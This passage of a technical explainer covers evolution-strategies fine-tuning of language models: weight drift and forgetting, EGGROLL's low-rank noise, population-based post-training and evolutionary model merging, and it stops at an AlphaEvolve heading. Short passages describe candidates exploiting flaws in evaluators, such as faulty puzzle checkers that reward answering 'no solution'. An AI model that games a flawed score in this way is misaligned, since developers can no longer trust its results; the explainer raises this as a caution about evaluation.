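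When the model trained on only one task, 300 iterations of ES gave better results than 100, especially in chemistry (76.5% against 68.1%). But in the four-task sequence, 300 iterations per task sharply reduced performance on the earlier tasks, so the main experiment used 100.

Stopping at 100 did not fully prevent forgetting. Averaged over three runs, Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% after its own stage to 64.9% at the end, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points in the final figure. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 37.4% to 20.3%, while under GRPO it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

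### Deriving the drift

The same paper explains the size of the weight changes with a short calculation. If a weight has no effect on the reward, ES still changes it in each iteration by (α/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ, where ε is the noise and Z is the standardised reward.

1. The noise values are independent of each other and of the rewards, with mean 0 and variance 1. The change therefore has mean 0 and variance (α²/N²) × Σ Zₙ².
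2. Standardising the rewards makes Σ Zₙ² equal to N, whatever the rewards were. The variance of the change is therefore α²/N.
3. Changes in different iterations are independent, so their variances add up. After T iterations the variance is α²T/N.
4. If d weights behave like this, the expected squared distance from the original model is α²dT/N.

This is a random walk. Each step goes in a random direction, so the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. For the Qwen3-4B runs, α = 0.00075, N = 30 and d is about 4 billion, so the squared distance should grow by 0.00075² × 4,000,000,000 / 30 = 75 per iteration. After 100 iterations the distance should be √7,500, or about 87.

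| Iterations in total | Predicted ES distance | Measured ES distance | Measured GRPO distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The prediction has no adjustable constants and assumes that every weight is irrelevant to the task, yet it is within 1% of the measurements. Almost all of the distance ES travels is therefore random drift. In a longer test of 500 iterations, the squared distance grew 3.6% more slowly than predicted for Qwen and 2.4% faster for Llama. The main exceptions were the normalisation weights, which rescale the signals passing between layers and make up a tiny fraction of the model. Many of these moved quickly and then stopped, as they would if the reward were limiting their movement.

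Step 2 also suggests why the drift continues after the model has learned the task. When all 30 candidates score nearly the same, the remaining differences contain little useful information, but dividing by their small standard deviation scales them up to the usual size. The weights therefore keep changing as fast as before, even though there is little left to gain. This would fit what Abdi and colleagues saw after iteration 200, when Countdown accuracy had levelled off but HellaSwag accuracy was still falling.

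### Why accuracy can survive

A distance of 87 spread over 4 billion weights means that a typical weight has moved by about 0.0014 (0.00075 × √(100/30)). This is slightly less than the noise of 0.0015 that ES adds to each candidate's weights. So after 100 iterations, the model is about as far from the original as each candidate is from the model it was made from. ES works only if candidates with that much noise can still do the task fairly often, so drift of the same size should do little harm, at least on that task.

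The model can learn the task even though nearly all of its movement is unrelated to it. In the simplest case in the paper, where the reward rises steadily in one direction, the expected movement in that direction is at most α per iteration, or 0.075 after 100 iterations. That is less than a thousandth of the total distance, but about 55 times the typical drift in any other single direction, because the steps that raise the reward all point the same way and add up, while the random ones mostly cancel.

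Two experiments support this account. The first averaged the weights of the final ES and GRPO models in different proportions. The two methods had moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions, but the averaged models did about as well on the four tasks as the two models they came from, and sometimes better. Most of the distance between the two models' weights therefore has little effect on performance on these tasks.

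The second experiment moved a model step by step in the direction ES had taken and, for comparison, in random directions. MMLU and IFEval scores declined similarly in both cases. Random drift is therefore harmless only up to some distance, beyond which it damages general abilities. The reward does not measure these abilities, so it cannot be used to detect the damage.

### Drift or overfitting?

In August 2026, Ba and colleagues argued that ES does not necessarily cause forgetting. Their ES models had moved 41 to 44 times as far as their GRPO models, but they found that most of the individual changes contributed little. They tested this by resetting the smallest changes to zero and measuring accuracy on the trained task again. The table, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the movement and the accuracy gain each reset removed for two models trained on GSM8K.

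| Model | Weight changes undone (%) | Squared distance removed (%) | Accuracy gain lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79 | 30 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92 | 59 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98 | 80 | 87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78 | 31 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93 | 62 | 81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98 | 83 | 95 |

Undoing the smallest changes, almost four-fifths of the total, removed very little of the gain, but those changes made up only about 30% of the squared distance. Resets that removed most of the movement also removed much of the gain. In a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, ES had slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K, so there was no gain to locate. The larger limitation is that this experiment measured only the trained task, and a change that contributes nothing to GSM8K may still affect general knowledge.

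Their tests on other tasks are more relevant. After training on GSM8K, single-answer accuracy averaged over five unrelated tasks changed by 0.0, +1.4 and −0.5 points for the three ES models, and by +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9 for the GRPO models. Accuracy fell on some individual tasks. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 27.6% to 24.9% under ES, and by almost as much under GRPO. But these tests showed no broad loss like the one on HellaSwag.

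Ba and colleagues suggest that the earlier forgetting came from overfitting to the 200 training problems, but they did not test this by varying the size of the training set. Their runs also used half the learning rate and fewer updates, about 234 (two passes through GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems in batches of 64) compared with 500 for Abdi and colleagues. By the random-walk formula, a typical weight would drift by about 0.0007 in their runs and 0.0020 in the earlier ones. Ba and colleagues' results therefore show that ES can be run without much forgetting, but not that three times as much drift would be harmless.

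The overfitting explanation also has to account for why GRPO kept its HellaSwag accuracy after training on an equally small set. A more direct test came from Cognizant, whose laboratory proposed ES for language models. In *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on 200 Countdown problems with three population sizes. Under the random-walk formula, a larger population should reduce the drift. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

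| Population | Countdown | Average of six other tasks | HellaSwag | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +45.3 (0.3) | −5.2 (4.7) | −8.2 (9.0) | −6.5 (2.6) |
| 128 | +48.6 (0.9) | −0.6 (1.9) | +0.5 (2.0) | −2.4 (0.7) |
| 256 | +48.4 (1.1) | +0.3 (1.8) | +0.1 (1.7) | 0.0 (1.7) |

The forgetting almost disappeared even though the training set was just as small. A larger population makes the search more accurate on those same 200 problems, so it should not prevent overfitting to them. There were only three runs, and the average loss at a population of 30 varies a lot between them, but the result on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is clearer. Random drift is therefore better supported than overfitting as an explanation. None of the four studies varied only the number of training examples, which would settle the question.

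Schweighofer and colleagues prefer to call these losses "performance drift" because some are temporary. In one run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points in the first 300 iterations and then returned to its original level. The weights kept moving away from their starting point, as a random walk in billions of dimensions does, so the damage depends on where the weights have drifted as well as how far. A team cannot count on a recovery, however, because the final drop in HellaSwag accuracy at this population size still averaged 8.2 points.

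GRPO also caused forgetting. A model trained with it on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, lost much of its accuracy on GSM8K. But across a range of models and tasks, the median change outside the trained task was −2.5 points for ES with a population of 30 and +0.3 for GRPO, so the concern about forgetting under ES at its usual settings is justified.

Scoring a population of 256 takes more than eight times as much computation as scoring one of 30. The study therefore proposes a less demanding remedy, anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly back towards their original values after each update. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) reports that this reduced the average loss from about 5 points to near zero with a population of 30, and added only 1 to 2% to the running time. The final weights were still much farther from the original than GRPO's,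 but the KL divergence on other tasks was about the same. This counts against the simplest version of the original explanation, that a larger weight change by itself means more forgetting.

### Checks that would catch these losses

An acceptance criterion for a fine-tuned model needs to include tests of abilities that the training did not target, with a maximum permitted loss set in advance for each. A single average across tasks is not enough, because a gain on one task can hide a loss on another. The score on one benchmark can also hide losses, since a model may solve new problems while failing ones it used to solve. Comparing the old and new models' answers to each question shows both the gains and the losses (a later section covers formal limits on such regressions).

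These tests also have to be large enough. At an accuracy of 80%, a benchmark the size of IFEval cannot reliably detect a two-point loss, so finding no drop on it would be weak evidence that nothing had changed. About 6,500 questions would reduce the standard error of the difference between two independent scores to 0.7 points. If both models answer the same questions, fewer questions are usually needed.

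Developers should run the tests on the exact weights they will deploy. Results from another training run are a poor substitute because final accuracy on an earlier task can vary by 8.8 points between runs. Results from an earlier checkpoint are no better because accuracy can fall and recover during training.

When a model is updated repeatedly, comparing each new version only with the one it would replace can miss a gradual decline. In the four-task experiment, ES lost 0.5, 0.8, 1.6 and 0.8 points on MMLU in successive stages. All four updates would have passed a rule that allowed each to lose up to two points, for a total loss of 3.7 points. The third would have failed if the same limit had also applied to the total loss from the original model.

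Benchmarks cover only abilities that someone has thought to test. KL divergence can help detect changes they miss, because it needs a varied set of prompts but no correct answers. It has to be measured on prompts unrelated to the training task, since ES can appear to change the model less than GRPO does on the trained task. It is also better at flagging possible damage than at ruling it out. Abdi and colleagues found that HellaSwag accuracy fell as KL divergence rose under ES, but found no such relationship under GRPO. Distance between weights is even less useful, as the results with anchored weight decay show.

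The four studies mostly measured knowledge, reasoning and reading. *CapTrack* (2026), a broader study of forgetting after other kinds of fine-tuning, found particularly strong changes in robustness and default behaviour, which tests of knowledge can miss. Safety behaviour is another gap, and Cognizant lists the effect of fine-tuning on it as a subject for its next phase of research. Until someone measures that effect, a team deploying an ES-tuned model would have to test for itself whether the model still refuses the requests it refused before.

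## How EGGROLL makes very large populations affordable

A larger population gives evolution strategies (ES) a more accurate update and less random drift, but a straightforward program has to handle a noise value for every model parameter for each extra candidate. EGGROLL (Evolution Guided General Optimisation via Low-rank Learning) avoids most of that extra work. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues introduced the method in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* in November 2025 and presented a revised version at ICML in 2026. Their largest population has 1,048,576 candidates, compared with the 30 that Qiu and colleagues used.

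### Why separate noise is slow on a GPU

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, and most of its computation is multiplying these matrices by vectors, the lists of numbers that represent the text. A graphics processor (GPU) does this quickly only if it can use each weight many times after fetching it from memory. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second but reads only 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it must perform about 300 operations for each byte it reads to run at full speed.

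Normally, every text in a batch uses the same weights, and for a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, a batch of 324 is enough to keep the processor busy. This sharing is lost if every candidate has its own noise. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, one candidate's noise consists of 16.8 million numbers, or 34 megabytes at two bytes each. Reading it takes about 10 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.03, so the processor is idle 99.7% of the time. A larger population doesn't help, because each new candidate adds another 34 megabytes to read.

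Qiu and colleagues avoided this by testing each candidate on 200 questions, which reuses the same noise 200 times. That works for a small population, but EGGROLL is for large ones, where every answer generated on the GPU can come from a different candidate.

### Noise built from two thin matrices

EGGROLL replaces the m × n noise matrix with

E = (1/√r) ABᵀ,

where A has m rows and r columns, B has n rows and r columns, and all their entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The number r is the rank, and most of the experiments use r = 1. Each entry of ABᵀ is a sum of r products with variance 1, so dividing by √r keeps the variance at 1 for any rank. With m = n = 4,096 and r = 1, the two thin matrices hold 4,096 numbers each, so 8,192 numbers replace 16.8 million.

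The program never builds E. For an input x, a candidate's layer computes

(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r) A(Bᵀx).

Suppose A = (1, −2), B = (0.5, 1) and x = (2, 1). The full noise matrix would have the rows (0.5, 1) and (−1, −2), and multiplying it by x gives (2, −4). The shorter route first multiplies B by x to get a single number, 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, and then multiplies A by that number, which also gives (2, −4).

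All candidates share W, so the GPU can compute Wx for the whole population in one efficient multiplication. The batch size needed to keep the GPU busy rises only from 324 to 352. EGGROLL reduces only the work added to each forward pass (one run of the model on an input), although the preprint's abstract describes the pass itself as taking less compute. Each candidate still needs its own Wx. At a width of 4,096, rank-one noise adds about 0.06% to the arithmetic.

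As in earlier work, the program regenerates the noise from seeds when needed. After scoring, it updates the weights by W ← W + (α/N) Σ fᵢEᵢ, where fᵢ is candidate i's fitness. (The first preprint's formula for the ES gradient has a minus sign, but the sign should be plus when maximising fitness, as in the preprint's own update rule.) At rank one, this sum is a single multiplication of two matrices, so the update doesn't require a full noise matrix either.

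In the ICML version, Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold speedup over ES with full noise, and up to 91% of the throughput of pure inference (running the model without training it). They timed one layer of width 8,192 on one GPU, with the noise generated beforehand, so these figures do not measure a complete training run. In cooperative games with very small networks, whole training runs were up to 2.4 times faster than with full noise.

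### What low rank costs

Every row of a rank-one matrix is a multiple of the same row, so a single candidate can't include most of the possible changes to W. The update can still make those changes because it adds up the changes from many candidates. A sum of N matrices of rank r can have a rank of up to min(Nr, m, n). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 1, 4,096 candidates can therefore produce a full-rank update. With 256 candidates, an update has a rank of at most 256, but the next update uses fresh noise and can move the weights in new directions. By contrast, when ES is used to train a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank addition to a frozen model, the adapter's rank stays low however large the population is.

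The entries of ABᵀ depend on each other, but no two of them are correlated, so on average the update to each weight reflects only that weight's own effect on fitness. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that when fitness is a linear or quadratic function of the weights, the average update equals the true gradient at every rank.

For other functions, EGGROLL's average update differs from the one full noise would give. Sarkar and colleagues prove that this error shrinks at the rate O(1/r) as the rank r grows, so at high ranks, doubling r halves the bound on the error. This is faster than the usual 1/√r rate for such approximations because the noise is symmetric around zero, which cancels the largest error term. The proof assumes that fitness is bounded, and it doesn't establish how large the error is at r = 1, where the method normally runs.

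Kaya and Hashemi at Purdue studied that case and found that the leading error from low rank is proportional to σ²/r, so reducing the noise scale σ helps more than raising the rank r. To show that the error can matter in principle, they constructed a function of a 2 × 2 matrix for which rank-one noise with σ = 1 pushes the weights away from the maximum, while rank-two noise pushes them towards it. But the σ used for language models is around 0.001, and in small blocks of a Qwen model the average update had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the true gradient at every rank tested.

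Rank-one noise also slightly increases the variance of the update, which is proportional to mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r. Only the last term comes from low rank, and at a width of 4,096 and r = 1 it adds 0.098% to the variance. In full training runs on Countdown and GSM8K, rank eight had no reproducible advantage over rank one and took 12 to 25% longer per iteration. Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004, however, cut the average reward by 70 to 100%.

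Sarkar and colleagues also compared EGGROLL with full-noise ES on 16 control tasks and games, tuning each method separately. EGGROLL did better on seven, about as well on another seven and worse on two.

### Reasoning tasks and GRPO

For most of their reasoning tests, Sarkar and colleagues used RWKV-7, a recurrent language model. Its memory use does not grow with the length of the text, which leaves room for more candidates. On Countdown, a version with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, using the same hardware for the same time. On GSM8K, with 7 billion weights and eight GPUs, EGGROLL generated 8,192 answers in parallel, compared with 256 for GRPO, and again scored higher. They chose the GSM8K learning rates for both methods using the same validation scores they reported, so both GSM8K results are probably a little high.

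EGGROLL's lead did not carry over to a standard transformer. The researchers used it to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 40,000 mathematics questions with a population of 2,048. They compared the results with figures from another group's RL run, matching the settings the two runs shared.

| Benchmark | Before training (%) | EGGROLL (%) | RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.2 | 75.8 | 67.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.4 | 37.3 | 33.5 |
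| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| AMC | 33.7 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| MinervaMath | 21.7 | 31.3 | 40.1 |
| Average | 28.0 | 41.4 | 41.4 |

The two models have identical averages, although they are good at different things. Their scores on AIME 2024 differ by one problem. The ICML abstract's description, "competitive with GRPO", is a fair summary of the evidence.

EGGROLL can also train models for which GRPO needs too much memory. Sarkar and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight RWKV model for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Its accuracy rose from 13 to 30% on AIME 2024, from 7 to 33% on AIME 2025 and from 11 to 13% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. They picked the saved version that did best on AIME 2024, so that score is inflated. The AIME 2025 result is better evidence, though it comes from only 30 problems.

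Kaya and Hashemi's results suggest that fine-tuning often doesn't need thousands of candidates, and nothing above shows that it does. The released EGGROLL code tests each set of noise twice, once added and once subtracted. Their variant, LOO-ROLL, tests each set once and compares its score with the average score of the other candidates, so the same number of evaluations covers twice as many sets. This halved the error of the update, but in 13 of 14 settings it made no clear difference to the result. Using the efficiency gain to make more updates worked much better. On MATH-500, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model received 523 updates instead of 200 in about 29 hours, and its accuracy was 52.8% instead of 44.7%.

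Ba and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested small populations. On GSM8K, a model with 0.5 billion weights got worse late in training with 8 or 16 candidates but kept improving with 32 or 64, while models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights did about equally well with 16 or 64. Beyond a few dozen candidates, then, EGGROLL's main benefit for fine-tuning may be that it uses the hardware more fully. Larger populations may also reduce forgetting. The random-walk formula in the previous section, which also applies to rank-one noise, predicts that going from 30 to 8,192 candidates at the same learning rate would cut the squared drift by a factor of 273, but the reasoning tests did not measure this.

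### Training a language model in integers

Large populations matter much more when training starts from random weights. To show this, Sarkar and colleagues designed EGG, a recurrent network that would be very hard to train with gradients. It has six layers and about 4.9 million weights, each a whole number from −127 to 127, and it uses only integer arithmetic, even during training. Clipping results to the permitted range provides the nonlinearity that neural networks normally get from activation functions, which EGG lacks.

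The update has to use integers as well. Candidates come in pairs with opposite noise, and the only result recorded for each pair is which candidate predicted the text better, or that they tied. These results act as votes on whether to raise or lower each weight, and a weight moves by one only if its total passes a threshold. Five results fit into one byte, so the results from a million candidates take only about 105 kilobytes, whatever the size of the model.

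The first preprint tested populations of up to 262,144 candidates and reported a test loss of 3.41 bits per byte. This loss measures how badly the model predicts the next byte. Assigning equal probabilities to all 256 bytes would give a loss of 8. Over the range tested, making the population eight times larger lowered the loss by about 0.4. The revised version tests up to 1,048,576 candidates and reports a loss of 3.40. A population of two did far worse on the same data.

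The small gain from the last increase may be due to a shortage of text. The main runs used 16 text sequences per step, but further tests in the revised paper suggest that a population needs about one sequence for every 4,096 candidates. By that rule, 16 sequences are enough for about 65,000 candidates, and a million candidates would need 256.

With a large enough population, EGG had a lower loss than a transformer of the same depth and width trained by plain stochastic gradient descent on the same amount of data per step. But the largest run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer, and developers normally train transformers with adaptive optimisers instead. The result shows that ES can train a language model from scratch, and can do so stably in integers, but it is practical only where data is scarce and computing power is plentiful.

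### Almost any score can be the target

According to Sarkar and colleagues, EGGROLL requires a fitness function and a system that can run many low-rank variants at once. Neither has to be differentiable, since ES needs no gradients. The system could include a calculator, a memory that stores discrete items or several interacting agents, and the score could depend only on the final outcome. Other groups have used the method for such cases. For example, *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies it to networks that communicate in all-or-nothing pulses. Gradients can sometimes still be useful in such cases, since *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026) points out that developers can substitute an artificial gradient for the missing one.

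Standard RL cannot easily optimise scores like Pass@K, because they apply to a group of answers and not to any one of them. Sarkar and colleagues used ES to train a small Qwen model directly on Pass@4, and its answers became more varied. When they trained it on single-answer accuracy, it moved towards giving the same answer every time. Whether ES preserves variety therefore depends on what the score rewards.

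This freedom makes the quality of the evaluator more important. ES uses only each candidate's score, so anything the score leaves out has no influence on the search. A large population also tries more candidates per update, which makes it more likely that one will exploit a flaw in the evaluator. Averaging offers only limited protection. Suppose 8,191 candidates score about 4,000, with a standard deviation of 200, and one exploits a flaw to score 21,000. After the usual standardisation, that one candidate accounts for almost half of the update's squared size. If the program uses ranks instead of raw scores, its share falls to about 0.04%. Ranking does not help when many candidates can exploit the same flaw.

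Sarkar and colleagues used ranks in an experiment on share trading. They pretrained a model on a year of orders for Google's shares, then used EGGROLL to train it to sell 30 shares in ten steps, with simulated profit as the score. The average profit rose from about 4,700 to 12,000 in the simulator's units. But they measured this profit on the same fixed period in January 2023 that they used for the EGGROLL training. The simulator also replays recorded orders from other traders, who cannot react to what the model does. A strategy that works only in that period, or only when other traders don't respond to it, would score just as well as a generally good one.

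Like the reasoning and pretraining experiments, the trading experiment tests whether EGGROLL can optimise a score, not whether the resulting model is ready for deployment. Before using the model, a firm would at least have to test it on other periods, in a market that responds to its orders, and with limits on the losses it could cause.

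## Evolving whole training runs

Population-based training applies selection to whole training runs but still trains each model with gradients, which evolution strategies do without. Several models train at once, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate. From time to time, a model that is doing badly copies the weights of one that is doing well, and its settings change slightly at random. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) and tested it on game-playing agents, translation and image generation.

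An ordinary search for settings trains many models from scratch and picks the best fixed combination. But the best learning rate early in training may be too high later. Population-based training changes the settings as the weights improve, so it produces a schedule of settings. With enough processors, it takes no longer than a single run. It also replaces runs that have collapsed with copies of better ones.

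Researchers rarely used the method on language models until Xu, Petrenko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple applied it in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026). Their version, PBPT, consists of several reinforcement learning runs in which a program checks each answer.

### When to copy and when to mutate

PBPT has no central coordinator. Each learner (a model with its settings) trains at its own speed on its own machine. After each validation test, it saves its weights, settings, score and running time to shared storage, then compares itself with the other learners.

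Each learner compares its score with its peers' scores at equal computing time. A learner that has run for 10 hours uses each peer's latest score from that peer's first 10 hours, even if the peer has since run for 14. Otherwise a learner could win just by having run longer. Comparing at equal numbers of training steps would also be unfair, because some settings make each step far slower.

In a population of eight, only the two lowest-scoring learners can change. Each measures how far it is behind the best score.

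1. If the gap is larger than both the standard deviation of the eight scores and 5% of the best score, the learner takes another learner's weights.
2. If the gap is smaller than that, but larger than both a tenth of the standard deviation and 2% of the best score, the learner keeps its weights and only its settings mutate.
3. If the gap is smaller still, the learner carries on unchanged.

Suppose the scores are 60, 60, 59, 59, 59, 59, 58 and 50. The standard deviation is about 3.1, so the threshold for replacing weights is 3.1 points and the threshold for mutating settings is 1.2. The learner that scored 50 is 10 points behind and gets new weights. The learner that scored 58 is 2 points behind and gets only new settings.

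The new weights come from a donor, which PBPT picks at random from the current top three and up to ten earlier saved versions that scored at least as well as the current best. In crossover, each of the recipient's settings then has an even chance of being replaced by the donor's. Finally, each setting has a 20% chance of mutating. A number goes up or down by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5, and a choice between options, such as two reinforcement learning objectives, switches. After any change, the learner trains for at least 40 more minutes before it can change again.

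Xu and colleagues replace weights cautiously because validation scores are noisy. The validation sets are small, to save computation, and the models' outputs are partly random. One set has 55 tasks, which each model attempts twice. At a success rate of 80%, the randomness in the outputs alone could give a score a standard error of up to 3.8 points. A rule that always replaced the lowest-ranked models, like one of the rules in the 2017 paper, could discard a good model after one unlucky test. Frequent copying also makes the population more uniform, which leaves fewer differences to select from.

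The rule is less strict than it looks. In any eight scores, the gap between best and worst is at least 1.9 times the standard deviation, so the last-placed learner always passes that half of the test. Only the 5% condition protects it, by requiring a gap of about four points when the best score is 80%. If the standard error were 1.9 points, the best and worst of eight equally good learners would be 5.4 points apart on average. The thresholds also don't depend on the size of the validation set. Jaderberg and colleagues had proposed an alternative that accounts for noise: a learner copies another only if a statistical test on their last ten scores finds a significant difference.

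A mistaken replacement usually does little harm, though, because the donor is probably no worse than the model it replaces. The replacement only selects a parent, and the run tests the offspring many more times.

### Eight learners against eight separate runs

Xu and colleagues compared a population of eight learners with eight independent runs on four benchmarks. For Gaia2, each learner started from the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and had four Nvidia B200 GPUs for 90 hours, so each method used 2,880 GPU-hours. For the other three benchmarks, each learner started from Qwen3.5-4B and had the same number of GPUs for 66 hours, or 2,112 GPU-hours per method. They had already tuned the initial settings by hand over several trial runs, which makes the independent runs a fairly strong baseline.

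| Benchmark | Kind of task | Training tasks | Validation tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | Logic puzzles | 161,213 | 229 | 998 |
| Nemotron | Science, mathematics, programming, following instructions | 81,725 | 512 | 512 |
| Gaia2 | Personal assistant using email, calendar and other apps | 458 | 153 | 189 |
| AppWorld | Writing code that operates everyday apps | 90 | 55 | 168 normal, 417 challenge |

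The next table gives test scores in percent, averaged over the last fifth of training. "Top learner" means the learner with the highest validation score.

| Test set | Average of eight: independent | Average of eight: PBPT | Top learner: independent | Top learner: PBPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
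| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

PBPT's average was also higher on Gaia2, where the paper shows the results only as a graph.

PBPT has the higher average on every test, but a team would normally deploy one model, so the top learners matter more. PBPT's top learner is well ahead of the top independent run on Nemotron and the normal AppWorld tasks, level on Enigmata and four points behind on the AppWorld challenge. Much of PBPT's higher average comes from improving the weakest learners. On Nemotron, its learner with the lowest validation score reached 60.9% on the test, compared with 44.5% for the equivalent independent run.

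Copying also makes the eight learners closely related, so their agreement counts as closer to one result than to eight. A second population on Nemotron, with a different random seed, averaged 59.8%, good evidence that the first result was not a fluke. With the 9-billion-weight model on the same benchmark, PBPT averaged 63.8% and the independent runs 55.0%.

### Recovery from poor settings

In another Enigmata experiment, every learner started with settings that were plausible but too aggressive, including twice the usual learning rate. The independent runs improved at first, then deteriorated to an average of 40.9%. PBPT reached 76.4%, slightly better than the independent runs with carefully tuned settings. By the end, the median learning rate in the population had fallen to about a quarter of its starting value.

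Most of the improvement came from copying. Without mutation, the population still reached 70.1% from the poor settings. From the tuned settings it reached 77.7%, the same as full PBPT within the noise, so mutation helped only when the starting settings were poor.

Both parts of PBPT were necessary on Nemotron. Learners that mutated their settings but never copied each other averaged 52.2%. Those that started with varied settings and trained independently averaged 45.9%, below the 49.3% of the ordinary runs. Xu and colleagues also combined the population's final settings into one configuration and used it to train eight new models from the beginning. These beat the original independent runs but not PBPT, so better fixed settings explain only part of PBPT's advantage.

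The settings PBPT could mutate included the evaluation temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. PBPT could therefore raise a score by changing how a model answered the test, which the independent runs could not do. With the temperature fixed, PBPT averaged 58.6% on Nemotron, so this advantage explains little of its lead.

All these decisions followed fixed rules. The experimenters also tried having a language-model agent make them, but found it fragile and sensitive to prompting. *LLMZero* (2026) uses such agents to choose training strategies for one line of training at a time, and suggests combining them with population-based training as the next step.

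### Separate data, repeated use

PBPT divides its data soundly. It uses the training tasks for gradients, the validation tasks for decisions about the population, and the test tasks only for reporting. For Gaia2, the three sets also come from different simulated worlds, each with its own users, emails and calendars, so a model cannot benefit from having memorised a user's data.

The weak point is how often the population reuses the same validation tasks. On AppWorld, a learner typically ran them every 0.45 hours, which adds up to more than 1,000 evaluations on the same 55 tasks. On Enigmata, the population made 82 replacements based on 229 puzzles. This reuse can let lucky scores accumulate (a later section covers the statistics).

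But PBPT was also ahead on average on the test tasks, so its gains were not mainly luck of this kind. It is harder to tell how much the validation scores were inflated. The highest score in the Enigmata population was 80.4% on validation and 79.4% on the test, but both are the best of many evaluations, and the two sets came from different sources. Comparing gains is more informative. In the 2017 translation experiment, population-based training raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, by 0.52 on the validation set but 0.35 on the test set, so about a third of the apparent gain did not carry over.

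Validation scores were also a poor guide to which learner to keep. On the AppWorld challenge, the PBPT learner with the lowest validation score got 67.2% and the one with the highest got 64.2%.

Xu and colleagues also found and repaired many faults in Enigmata's puzzles and answer checkers before the main experiments. In one sliding-tile puzzle, about half of the boards had no solution, so a model that always answered "no solution" would have earned about half the marks. The checker for two arithmetic games accepted operators the rules did not allow, and the magic-square checker rejected almost half of its own reference answers. As with the transaction scheduler, separate test data would not have exposed a model that exploited these faults.

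The paper reports no test of forgetting, so it is unclear whether the winning models lost abilities outside the trained tasks.

### Evolving recipes for finished models

PBPT's crossover mixes settings, but each learner takes its weights from a single donor. Model merging combines the weights of several finished models into one model, without further training. Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI used evolutionary search to choose how much of each model to use (*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, 2024).

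The experiment merged one model that was good at Japanese with two that were good at mathematics, all descended from Mistral 7B. Each recipe specified what share of each model's changes from Mistral to keep and how strongly to apply them. The search tried 1,000 recipes and scored each on 1,069 mathematics problems in Japanese. On 250 other problems, the winning merge got 52.0% right, while the best of the three original models got 30.0%. Merging by the same method with standard settings gave 35.2%, and fine-tuning one of the original models on the 1,069 problems gave at most 43.2%.

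For the search, Akiba and colleagues translated the part of GSM8K's test set that their own final test did not use. They did not use GSM8K's training set because the mathematics models had already trained on it, so the models' scores there meant little. The search also had little room to overfit, because it adjusted only six numbers and used more than 1,000 problems. A more elaborate merge, which also rearranged layers, scored 55.2%. Its lead is less certain, because the standard error on 250 problems is about three points and the reported score is the best of several combinations of models.

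Later methods search more freely. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) splits two models at a random point and mixes the parts before and after it in different proportions. Merging tends to make a population uniform, so the method divides a fixed reward for each problem among the models that solve it. A model that solves problems the others cannot therefore scores well even if its overall accuracy is modest. *Hyper-ES* (2026), which combines merging with evolution strategies, adjusts 960 numbers, compared with six in the earlier recipe, so the search has many more ways to fit its validation set by chance.

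*EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains small neural networks on the merging recipes tried so far to propose better ones. It merged ten versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a separate recipe for each of eight benchmarks. The merged models beat the base model by an average of 11.8 points on the validation data and 9.3 on the test data. Most of the average gain therefore carried over to the test data, but on MMLU-Pro the gain fell from 15.8 points to 1.7. The MMLU-Pro validation scores are all multiples of 1/70, which suggests that the validation set had only 70 questions.

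They also searched for a single merge that would do well on all eight benchmarks. Their reported average of 38.0% for this merge combines validation and test scores. On the test data alone, it averages 35.5%, compared with 32.7% for the base model and 37.3% for using the best of the ten original models on each benchmark.

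## AlphaEvolve and the programs Google put into production

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, produces computer programs that an engineer can read, whereas evolution strategies, population-based training and model merging produce new model weights. It became known partly for mathematical results, such as a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Google has also used it on its own data centres and chips, so some of the programs it found had to pass checks outside the search. Google has published far more about those checks for some programs than for others.

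### How the search works
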